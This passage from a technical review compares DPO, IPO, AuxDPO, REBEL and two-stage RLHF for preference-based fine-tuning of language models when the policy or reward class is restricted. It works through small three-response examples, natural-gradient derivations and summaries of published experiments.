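with the covariance and variance taken over responses from π_ref. This is the least-squares slope of the reward on the feature, divided by β. For small reward differences, each of DPO's divergences is close to ⅛(Δr − Δr̂)², so DPO also does least squares. If the pairs are independent draws from π_ref, it finds the same slope. So DPO should come close to the RLHF optimum when β is large, reward differences are small and the pairs come from the reference policy.

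### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues break the last of these conditions in an example with one prompt and three responses. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the class is the earlier one with a single weight:

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

It has no policy that favours both response 1 and response 2 over response 3, as π* does. Each pair, taken alone, calls for a different θ:

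| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference in implicit reward | θ that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5/β |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | βθ | 1/β |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2/β |

If nearly all the labels are on responses 1 and 3, DPO gives θ ≈ 1/β. At β = 10 the policy is proportional to (1.105, 0.905, 1), so the expected reward is (1.105 + 2 · 0.905)/3.010, or about 0.968. The reference policy's expected reward is 1. If each pair has the same number of labels, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

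σ(2βθ) + σ(βθ) = 0.694,

and θ ≈ −0.43/β.

For the RLHF optimum, the feature is (1, −1, 0). Its covariance with the reward is −1/3 and its variance is 2/3, so θ ≈ −0.5/β. At β = 10 this gives an expected reward of 1.017. (The exact optimum at β = 10 is θ = −0.053, with a reward of 1.018.)

For IPO, the best log-ratio gaps (p − ½)/β on the three pairs are −0.231/β, 0.231/β and 0.381/β, and the class can produce gaps of 2θ, θ and −θ. If responses 1 and 3 dominate, θ ≈ 0.23/β. With equal counts, least squares gives

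θ = (2 · (−0.231) + 0.231 − 0.381)/(6β) ≈ −0.10/β.

| Method | Labels | βθ | Policy at β = 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 |
| RLHF, true reward | none | −0.5 | (0.317, 0.350, 0.333) | 1.017 |
| DPO | equal counts | −0.43 | (0.319, 0.348, 0.333) | 1.014 |
| DPO | mostly 1 and 3 | 1 | (0.367, 0.301, 0.332) | 0.968 |
| IPO | equal counts | −0.10 | (0.330, 0.337, 0.333) | 1.003 |
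| IPO | mostly 1 and 3 | 0.23 | (0.341, 0.326, 0.333) | 0.992 |

With unbalanced labels, both losses lower the probability of the best response. IPO lowers it less only because the same β regularizes IPO about four times as strongly. IPO also fails to maximize its own objective, the win rate against the data policy minus the KL penalty. If the labels are unbalanced because the data policy rarely writes response 2, the best policy in the class under that objective still has θ ≈ −0.10/β, while minimizing the IPO loss gives 0.23/β.

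The differences in the table are small because β = 10 keeps the policies close to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, DPO with unbalanced labels produces response 1 more than 99.9 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 1.00. DPO with equal counts gets 1.97, and the RLHF optimum gets almost exactly 2.

If pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are labeled equally often, θ turns positive once pair 1–3 is labeled more than 3.65 times as often as either. The threshold is the same for DPO and IPO because both gradients point in the same direction at θ = 0. If the pairs are independent draws from a data policy that produces responses 1 and 3 equally often, response 2 must make up less than about 12 percent of the draws. The uniform reference policy would not produce such data, although Gopalan and colleagues note that all-policy coverage holds for it.

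Sampling from the reference policy is not a complete defence either. Take rewards of 10, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and the class π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^(−5θ), e^(4θ)). At β = 10 and with equal counts, RLHF raises the expected reward by 0.014 and DPO lowers it by 0.003. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences, so response 1's large reward advantage has little influence on DPO, and the small difference between responses 2 and 3 has more. The reference policy covers all three responses, but the reward differences are too large for the least-squares approximation to hold.

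### From three responses to a language model

The example proves that accurate preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimization do not guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. It can't show how often a language model gets worse in this way. In the example, a single weight determines the probabilities of all three responses, and the only pair that contributes much to the loss favors the wrong sign for that weight. A network with billions of weights can fit many comparisons at once, and its remaining errors need not consistently lower the probability of the best responses.

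In real data, most pairs appear only once, so the mix of kinds of comparison takes the place of the counts. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, like the Olmo 3 preference data, has few labels that separate a good response from a very good one. If the network cannot fit all of these distinctions, it will lose the ones that are rare in the data. A developer who suspects this could hold out some comparisons between good responses and check whether training made the model's implicit rewards worse on them.

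Gopalan and colleagues also varied trainable capacity by training the last 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the layers in models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses tended to rise with the share of layers trained, with smaller gains beyond 75 percent. A policy class that is too small would explain this, but extra capacity would probably help most losses anyway. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a freely adjustable correction to the reward of each training response.

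### When the reward class is also limited

The comparison so far assumes that RLHF has the true reward. In practice RLHF has to learn it, and the reward model's class may also be too small to contain it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* covers the cases where the policy class, the reward class, both or neither are too small, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimization. It scores each method by J with the true reward.

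| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and the two classes express the same rewards | Both methods give the same policy |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either method can win |

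To show that DPO can do worse than RLHF, the paper uses what amounts to the class (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) again, with a uniform reference policy and rewards R, R and 0. The labels treat responses 1 and 2 identically, so the DPO loss is symmetric in θ and has its minimum at the reference policy, θ = 0, whatever R and β are. RLHF can do better by moving θ in either direction, because both directions take probability away from response 3. For R = 12, β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2, J rises from 8 at the reference policy to 9.93 at the RLHF optimum. When R is at most 3β, RLHF has no advantage because the penalty keeps it at the reference policy too.

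The reverse case uses the same responses but limits the reward model instead of the policy. The policy is tabular, and the reward model can only assign multiples of (1, −1, 0), plus a constant. The best fit is a constant reward, so RLHF leaves the policy at the reference. DPO fits the preferences exactly. With R = 1 and β = 1, DPO reaches J = 0.76, compared with 0.67 for RLHF. A developer who pairs a small reward model with a large policy therefore can't assume that RLHF's extra stage helps.

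When the reward class consists of exactly the policy class's implicit rewards, both methods fit the same functions to the same labels and obtain the same reward, r̂ = β log(π_DPO/π_ref). RLHF then maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_DPO),

and the maximum is at π_DPO, which is in the class. This argument needs neither realizability nor Bradley–Terry preferences, only a unique best fit. It applies to the example of Gopalan and colleagues as well. If the reward model could only express multiples of (1, −1, 0), two-stage RLHF on the unbalanced labels would also end at θ = 1/β. RLHF avoids DPO's mistake there only if its reward model can represent what the policy cannot.

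When the policy and reward classes are both too small and one is larger, the paper's constructions prove that neither method always wins, but they are too artificial to indicate how much the methods would differ in practice. In one construction, the reward class contains a single reward function, which wrongly ranks one of the two best responses last. RLHF still beats DPO, with J = 0.73 against 0.67, because this wrong reward happens to break the symmetry that keeps DPO at the reference policy. In another, DPO beats RLHF with a larger reward class, but only by about 0.000005.

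Sampling fresh pairs from the current policy doesn't remove the problem either. In the example with rewards R, R and 0, a version of DPO that samples them with a specially designed rule still doesn't change the policy. But when the reward and policy classes match and both are too small, sampling from the current policy can lead DPO to a better policy than RLHF finds.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tests the cases on GPT-2 large (774 million weights), using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or when both were. These runs used DPO with fresh pairs, so they are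 at best indirect evidence about training on a fixed dataset. Also, training every layer does not ensure that the class contains π*.

The paper also attributes DPO's win over PPO in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also won when PPO was trained on the true scores.

### When the reward is sparse

Even when a policy class contains π*, finding it can take far more data than learning the reward with a reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a case in which each response has two tokens, a and b. The reward is a weighted sum of token features. Only k of the d features have nonzero weights for the first token, and the proof assumes the second token's weights are known.

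A reward model has to learn only the k nonzero weights. The policy has a harder task, because the right probability for a also depends on what is likely to follow it:

log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) = log Σ_b π_ref(b | a) · exp(r(a, b)/β) − log Z.

The sum mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits, so the weights that the policy must learn for its first token can all be nonzero. The paper proves the following rates for the mean squared error in reward differences on n comparisons, up to constants:

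| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model with at most k nonzero weights | at most k log d/n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights | at most √(k log d/n) |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | at most d/n |
| DPO with any estimator, for n of order d² or more | at least d/n |

The paper cites earlier work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of its features. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the error is 345/n for the sparse reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, about a threefold difference. But finding the best k features generally requires searching over subsets, which is impractical at this size. The penalized fit is practical, but the theorem does not establish an advantage for it, because its error bound is below d/n only for fewer than about 2,900 comparisons, and the lower bound for DPO applies only from around a million comparisons.

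The paper extends the separation to the policy's shortfall in J. With the sparse reward model, RLHF's shortfall is at most of order √(dk log d/n). DPO's is at least of order d²/n when n is at least of order d². In the same example, ignoring constants, these bounds separate the methods only between about one million and three million comparisons. Beyond that, DPO's lower bound falls below RLHF's upper bound, so the theorem no longer shows which method is better.

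The separation also depends on the model generating one token at a time. If a log-linear policy scores whole responses with the same features as the reward model, both have the same weights to learn and need the same amount of data. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model built on GPT-2 large learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and the advantage appeared as the data became scarcer. This agrees with the theory, though it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

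### Simple rewards and complicated policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle of why the two-stage route often gives better models than DPO. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements, so this route can lose information about what raters want but can't create any.

They first prove that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting Π directly to the comparisons. In this result, β = 1 and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, so there is no reference policy. The reward class consists of the log-probabilities that policies in Π assign to whole responses. The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, as long as the optimization is exact and the minimizers are unique. With a reference policy,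 their version of the theorem also assumes that Π contains the best-fitting policies among all policies. It needs this assumption because their reward class uses plain log-probabilities. For a class of implicit rewards, which already include the reference policy, the argument in the previous part of this section works without it.

The proposed explanation for the gap in practice is that a reward can be much simpler than its optimal policy. Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if it ends with a question mark and 0 otherwise. A reward model can compute this from the last character alone. Suppose also that the reference policy starts half its responses with "Would" and half with "The", and that 90 percent of the "Would" responses and 10 percent of the "The" responses end with a question mark. At β = 1, the optimal policy starts with "Would" 68 percent of the time, even though the reward doesn't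 depend on the first word. To choose the first word with the right probability, the policy has to account for how likely each beginning is to lead to a question mark.

In general, the optimal policy's choice of each token depends on a soft Q-function, which for the entropy version is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(ξ)),

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and the sum runs over every complete response ξ that begins with s and a. A language model's output scores for the next token play the role of Q. Going from Q to the policy takes only a softmax, but going from r to Q means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's formula expresses the reward through the policy, so DPO still has to learn the complicated object. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze. A few examples of paths that reach the exit may be enough to learn what counts as success, while a policy needs to know which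 way to turn at every junction.

They hypothesize that a network trained on comparisons learns a simple reward from relatively little data, even if its class also contains complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all of Π. They prove that RLHF on a restricted reward class R_sim gives the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for some reward in R_sim. The proof assumes that Π contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that R_sim contains the reward implied by the maximum-likelihood policy. The hypothesis is therefore about limited data, and the gap between RLHF and DPO should vanish with enough comparisons unless the policy class itself is too small.

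### Tests on summarization

Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same 92,900 comparisons. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. GPT-4o judged the resulting policies on 600 test prompts.

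The two-stage route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels. The constant gap is compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't test its central prediction, that the gap closes with enough data.

Further experiments count against some rival explanations. One is that sampled summaries helped simply by giving the optimizer more data, but adding prompts to nearly triple the training set barely changed the result. Another is that reward models only benefited from more varied data, but a further round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the summaries came from the starting policy and GPT-4o labelled them.

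They also compared three kinds of reward model on held-out comparisons. A model that scores whole summaries predicted preferences best, one built from a policy's token probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when they used each model to choose the best of many sampled summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose about as well as models of the policy's size, which suggests that the reward for this task is indeed simple.

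The most direct tests are designed to remove the difference in complexity. In one, the task was to write a two-word summary, which takes almost no planning. The two-stage route improved on DPO by only about 1 point, which is close to what chance could produce with the 6,000 prompts used. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model would need the human summary to compute this score, and a policy that had the summary could simply output it. The two-stage route gave no improvement here, even though a slight gain from a second pass of ordinary DPO showed there was room to improve.

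These results support the hypothesis, but each test changes more than complexity. The two-word task also replaces human labels with GPT-4o's and leaves far less room for one summary to be better than another. ROUGE-L rewards may be so hard to learn from the prompt alone that the reward model gave the policy little useful signal. The main comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. The two-stage runs used pairs with the largest differences among 25 samples, and rescaled the reference model's output scores tenfold to match the sampling temperature, which ordinary DPO did not do. Both choices could affect how far the policy moved, independently of any difference between learning a reward and learning a policy.

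## Losses derived for a restricted policy class

Rafailov et al. and Azar et al. first solve for the best policy among all policies, then fit a network to the resulting formula. A derivation can instead start from the network's weights. This gives a different formula for the optimum and a modified DPO loss with a guarantee for restricted policy classes that holds only when β is large.

### The optimum as a natural-gradient step

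Let θ₀ be the weights of the reference policy. The KL-regularized objective J is now a function of the d weights θ. When β is large, the best θ is close to θ₀, so Gopalan and colleagues approximate J around θ₀. Write

v(x, y) = ∇ log π_θ(y | x) at θ = θ₀.

This vector has one entry per weight, which gives the effect of that weight on the log-probability of y. For every prompt, the average of v over responses from π_ref is zero, because the probabilities have to keep summing to 1. The expected reward is then approximately linear in the change of weights, and the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

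E[r] under π_θ ≈ E[r] under π_ref + (θ − θ₀) · b, where b = E[r(x, y) v(x, y)],

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀), where F = E[v(x, y) v(x, y)ᵀ].

The averages in b and F are over responses from π_ref. F is the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how much a given change of weights changes the policy. Putting both approximations into J and setting the gradient to zero gives

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁺ b.

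F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, which acts as an inverse on directions that change the policy and maps the rest to zero. The vector b is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying it by F⁺ gives the natural gradient, which measures step length by the change in the policy instead of the change in the weights. The RLHF optimum is therefore one natural-gradient step of size 1/β. For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the formula is useful for analysis but impractical to compute directly.

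The same step solves the regression that minimizes the average of (r(x, y) − c(x) − β(θ − θ₀) · v(x, y))² over responses from π_ref, with a free constant c(x) for each prompt. With a single feature, the step is the slope Cov(φ, r)/(β · Var(φ)) from the previous section.

The step's length is of order 1/β, and the approximation drops terms of order 1/β² from J. In the three-response example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and the class (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), the formula gives θ = −0.5/β. At β = 10 that is −0.050, close to the exact optimum of −0.053. At β = 1 the formula gives −0.5, only half the exact optimum of −1.0. For a general network, Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors fall below any chosen tolerance once β is above some threshold. The threshold depends on bounds for the derivatives of the network's log-probabilities, and nobody knows these bounds for a language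 model.

### Rewards that lead to the same policy

The reward enters the formula only through b. Adding a function δ to the reward therefore leaves the step unchanged exactly when

E[δ(x, y) v(x, y)] = 0, with y from π_ref.

The functions δ that satisfy this form the null space. They are the solutions of d equations in m unknowns, where m is the number of prompt–response pairs, so the null space has at least m − d dimensions. For a tabular policy, it contains only functions of the prompt alone, which gives the equivalence between rewards that Rafailov and colleagues use. For a network, it is much larger, and the same weights can be optimal for very different rewards because the network cannot adjust its policy to reflect the difference.

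In the three-response example, v is (1, −1, 0), and the condition reduces to δ₁ = δ₂. Subtracting 1.5 from the first two rewards turns (1, 2, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the implicit reward of the policy at θ = −0.5/β. In general, to first order, the implicit reward of the RLHF optimum is the reward with the smallest mean square under π_ref among all those equivalent to the true one.

Gopalan and colleagues treat the implicit rewards of a policy class as a curved surface in the space of all rewards. A large β stretches this surface until it is nearly flat around the reference policy. The true reward lies off the surface. It equals the implicit reward of the RLHF optimum plus a remainder in the null space, which should have no effect on the policy. But DPO fits the whole reward using only θ, so when the comparisons weight some pairs more heavily than others, part of the remainder affects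 the fitted θ.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO gives the remainder variables of its own. It minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(σ(Δr) ‖ σ(Δr̂ + δ(x, y) − δ(x, y′)))

over both θ and δ, where δ must lie in the null space. To first order, the implicit rewards and the null space together make up all possible rewards, so the two can match the true reward exactly. Every term is then zero, and the counts n no longer affect the answer. Multiplying the matched reward by v and averaging removes δ, which leaves βF(θ − θ₀) = b, the equation for the RLHF optimum.

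Proposition 9 of Gopalan and colleagues states that, for any tolerance ε and a large enough β, the minimum is at θ* up to an error of order ε. This would be a weak statement about the weights, because θ₀ is itself within order 1/β of θ*. The expansion supports the stronger claim that the distance between the AuxDPO solution and θ* is of order 1/β², while the step from θ₀ is of order 1/β. In the three-response example, this distance is about 0.25/β² for large β. The proposition assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and unlimited data. Its proof also needs enough different comparisons on each prompt to determine all the reward differences, which a dataset with one pair per prompt does not provide.

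Suppose that β = 1 in the same example and that pair 1–3 has ten times as many labels as each of the other pairs. DPO then lowers the expected reward from 1.00 to 0.90, while AuxDPO raises it to 1.20. The RLHF optimum reaches 1.42, so AuxDPO avoids DPO's drop in reward but misses much of the possible increase, because β = 1 is not large here.

AuxDPO does less well on the example with rewards R, R and 0. Those rewards lie in the null space, so AuxDPO returns the reference policy for every R and β, as DPO does. The reference policy is the right answer up to R = 3β. But at R = 12 and β = 1 it has J = 8, and if θ is unbounded, the class contains a policy that almost always writes response 1 and has J = 10.90.

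### One correction for every response

With n comparisons, AuxDPO trains 2n corrections, one for each response in the data, and replaces the null-space condition with a penalty:

(1/n) Σᵢ −log σ(r̂(y_w,ᵢ) − r̂(y_l,ᵢ) + δ_w,ᵢ − δ_l,ᵢ) + λ · ‖(1/2n) Σᵢ (δ_w,ᵢ v_w,ᵢ + δ_l,ᵢ v_l,ᵢ)‖².

Without the penalty, the optimizer could bring the loss close to zero by raising the correction δ_w and lowering the correction δ_l on every pair, without changing the policy.

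The penalty discourages the most direct version of this. Suppose that every δ_w is c and every δ_l is −c. The vector inside the penalty is then c/2 times the average of v_w − v_l, and that average is, up to a constant factor, the direction of DPO's first training step. The penalty on a common correction is therefore largest when the gradients are large and the pairs push the weights in the same direction. At λ = 1, if the average of v_w − v_l has length 1, the best common correction is c = 0.74, which cuts the weight of each pair in the DPO gradient from 0.5 to 0.19. If the length is 10, the weight stays at 0.49. The effect of λ thus depends on the scale of the gradients, and a value that works for one model may let the corrections absorb much of the signal in another.

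The exact condition is d equations in 2n unknowns, and Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically far below d for large models. If the 2n gradient vectors are linearly independent, the only solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Their implementation for large models applies the penalty batch by batch and adds a small term that keeps the corrections away from zero. The method's behavior then depends on the balance between these two terms, which Proposition 9 doesn't cover. In addition, the sum over the data estimates the null-space condition only if the responses come from the reference policy, but in some of the experiments they are answer options from a benchmark.

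### Results with language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three models and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten answer options each. For MMLU-Pro, they paired the correct option with a wrong one. They trained either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on 80 percent of the benchmark, with the rest held out for testing. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model before fine-tuning, in percent.

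| Model | Benchmark | Trained on benchmark: DPO | AuxDPO | Trained on UltraFeedback: DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
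| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO did better than DPO in every row, usually by a wider margin after training on UltraFeedback. IPO beat AuxDPO for the 1B Llama model on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training, 14.6 to 12.5.

Accuracy in this table is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The model doesn't generate any text in this test. The measure leaves out the reference policy, so it differs from the implicit-reward ranking that the DPO loss trains, and it depends on response length. Most importantly, it is not an estimate of J, the quantity that AuxDPO is supposed to improve. The one-weight examples show that a policy can rank most pairs correctly and still lower the expected reward.

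A second test on MMLU-Pro compares the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generates with the correct ones, which is closer to what a user would see:

| Training data | Untrained | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, such as history (from 38.1 to 32.6 percent) and law (from 27.3 to 23.6 percent), while training with AuxDPO raised it to 47.4 and 34.5 percent. A general preference dataset is unlikely to teach a model much history, so a good part of these gains probably comes from using existing knowledge better, for example by giving a clear final answer.

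If the restricted policy class limits DPO, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change. Consistent with this, Gopalan and colleagues report a larger advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last layer, or only a small low-rank update to it. But AuxDPO's 2n additional variables and second penalty also change how the optimizer behaves, and the experiments include no control with corrections that ignore the null space.

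### The same expansion for IPO and DPO

A tabular derivation can still lead to a loss that suits a restricted class, and IPO turns out to be such a case. Suppose that both responses in a pair are independent draws from π_ref, which is the setting that Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, use to present IPO. Write q(x, y) for the win rate of y against π_ref. In its variance form, the IPO loss is a least-squares fit of the log-ratio u(y) to q/β. Near the reference policy, u(y) is approximately (θ − θ₀) · v(x, y), so the minimum satisfies

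βF(θ − θ₀) = E[q v].

This is the equation for the natural-gradient step with the win rate q in place of the reward, and q is the reward in IPO's objective. Minimizing the IPO loss over a restricted class therefore gives, to first order, the best policy in that class under the IPO objective. IPO needs no auxiliary variables to do this because its squared error matches the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence.

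DPO is different, because its implicit rewards do not become small as β grows. They equal β(θ − θ₀) · v, and the factor β compensates for the smaller step. With the same sampling and Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's first-order condition is

E[q̂ v] = E[q v],

where q̂ is the win rate that the implicit rewards predict. If all reward differences are small, both sides are nearly linear in the rewards, and the condition reduces to βF(θ − θ₀) = b, the RLHF optimum. If the differences are large, the logistic curve bends and the two solutions differ, however large β is.

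As a check on this, the table gives β(θ − θ₀) for the three-response examples in the limit of large β, with pairs drawn from the reference policy. The values in the IPO column apply both to the IPO loss and to the best policy in the class under IPO's objective.

| Rewards | Policy class | θ₀ | RLHF optimum | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
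| 0.1, 0.2, 0 | (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| 1, 2, 0 | (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 10, 1, 0 | (e^θ, e^(−5θ), e^(4θ)) | 0 | 0.119 | −0.018 | −0.005 |

In the first row DPO stops 15 percent short of the RLHF optimum, and with rewards a tenth as large the difference almost disappears.

In the third row, the reference policy produces response 1 in 87 percent of cases and response 2 in 2 percent. The sign of DPO's shift depends on how the pairs are sampled. Pairs from the reference policy move DPO by 0.43/β, close to the RLHF optimum. Equal counts of all three pairs move it by −0.43/β, and at β = 1 the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Balancing the counts is not a general remedy, and it worked in the earlier example because the reference policy was uniform.

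The last row shows the limit of IPO's advantage. IPO finds the best policy for its own objective, but this slightly lowers the expected reward. Both DPO and IPO depend on the comparisons only through E[q v], the gradient of the win rate. In this example, the direction that raises the win rate lowers the expected reward, because response 1 wins its comparisons by a huge margin and the size of that margin barely affects the win rate.

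IPO also needs a large β for its loss to give nearly the optimum of its objective. In the first row's example, the loss gives θ = −0.10 at β = 1, and the exact optimum is −0.11. At β = 0.25, which restrains IPO about as much as β = 1 restrains DPO, the loss gives −0.41 and the exact optimum is −0.69. If the pairs do not come from π_ref, the least-squares fit weights the responses differently from the KL penalty, and the loss's solution does not match the optimum even to first order, as happened with the unbalanced labels.

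### Regression on relative rewards

If a developer has a reward function, such as a trained reward model, the squared loss can use the rewards themselves. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this over several rounds. In each round the current policy π_t writes a response y, a base distribution μ supplies a second response y′, and the next policy minimizes the average of

(β · [log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/π_t(y′ | x))] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])².

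The loss comes from the same tabular formula as DPO, and Z(x) cancels in the same way. (Gao and colleagues write 1/η for β.) However, Gao and colleagues use the formula differently. They acknowledge that no network can satisfy it at every response, and they use the squared error to measure how close a policy comes to satisfying it.

If both responses come from π_ref, REBEL's first-round loss is β² times IPO's exact loss, with the reward in place of the win rate. To first order, minimizing it therefore gives the RLHF optimum in the class, however large the reward differences are. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for every round. When the log-ratios are linearized, the minimum-norm solution of the regression is a natural-gradient step, with the Fisher matrix averaged over π_t and μ. REBEL can thus approximate natural-gradient steps with ordinary training, without forming the Fisher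 matrix.

The guarantee does not require realizability. It assumes that in every round the average squared error on the training distribution is at most ε. After T rounds, with a suitable β, at least one of the policies π̂ along the way satisfies

E[r] under π_c − E[r] under π̂ ≤ O(√(1/T) + √(C · ε)),

where C is the largest ratio π_c(y | x)/μ(y | x), as in single-policy coverage. The bound concerns expected reward with no KL term. Each round penalizes distance from the previous policy only, and in the tabular case T exact rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/T. A developer who wants to stay near the original reference policy has to include that in the reward or stop early.

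ε now includes the error caused by the limits of the policy class. More data removes the sampling error but not the part of the reward differences that the class cannot express. In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, the best fit at the uniform policy still has ε = 1. The bound then excludes almost nothing, since the rewards span only 2. REBEL would still do well from there, because repeated small steps lead towards always writing response 2. From θ₀ = 2, the same steps lead towards always writing response 1, for a reward of 1. This is compatible with the theorem because, if μ is the current policy, C for the better policy grows without limit as the current policy's probability of response 2 approaches zero. Gao and colleagues argue that ε should be small for large transformers because they are flexible enough to fit reward differences. A developer can check this directly by measuring the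 squared error on fresh pairs, but cannot check DPO's realizability assumption that way.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL by using Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's summary to a human-written one.

| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
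| 2.8 billion | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison because it has the same training loop as REBEL but uses only which response has the higher reward. REBEL also uses the size of the difference, and it scored 7 to 8 points higher. Some of this gap may come from Iterative DPO's labels being deterministic, since the tabular DPO loss has no minimizer on such labels. REBEL's policies moved slightly further from the starting model than PPO's, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.3 at the smaller model size.

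The advantage was smaller in a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same pairs, the best and worst of five sampled responses. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL's length-corrected win rate was 48.3 percent and DPO's was 44.9, but their uncorrected rates were nearly equal at 41.8 and 41.6. Two further rounds of REBEL raised its corrected win rate to 49.7 percent but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.0. The bound applies to the reward model's scores, and these benchmarks use a different judge, so benchmark results need not improve with more rounds even though the bound's √(1/T) term shrinks.

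### DPO as Gaussian estimation

Training can restrict a policy just as its architecture can, so even a tabular policy is restricted in practice. Hu and colleagues trained a policy with one free logit for each of three responses, once with DPO and once with RLHF on the true reward. The two solutions agreed, but when they added the same weight-decay penalty to both, the solutions differed, and a stronger penalty increased the difference. Early stopping has a similar effect, since it limits the policy to what it can reach in a given number of steps.

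Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, respond by deriving the DPO loss without any optimal policy. The steps are already in the 2024 paper. For each comparison, define

t = (π(y_l | x)/π(y_w | x))^(β/2) and t_ref = (π_ref(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_w | x))^(β/2).

Both are small when the policy in question favours the preferred response. Now treat (t, t_ref) as a draw from a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and the same unknown variance γ in both directions. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

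(t² + t_ref²)/(2γ) + log γ.

The best γ for this comparison is (t² + t_ref²)/2, and substituting it gives log(t² + t_ref²) plus a constant. Dropping the constant and subtracting log t_ref², which does not depend on π, gives log(1 + t²/t_ref²), which is the DPO loss.

Each step is an identity for a single comparison, so the derivation holds for any policy class and any constraint on training. It is this general because it guarantees nothing about the result. A Gaussian with mean zero is a strange model for two quantities that are always positive, especially when the policy being trained controls one of them. Hu and colleagues say they do not believe preference data are Gaussian. They take the exercise to show that a loss should be judged by its properties in use, not by its derivation.

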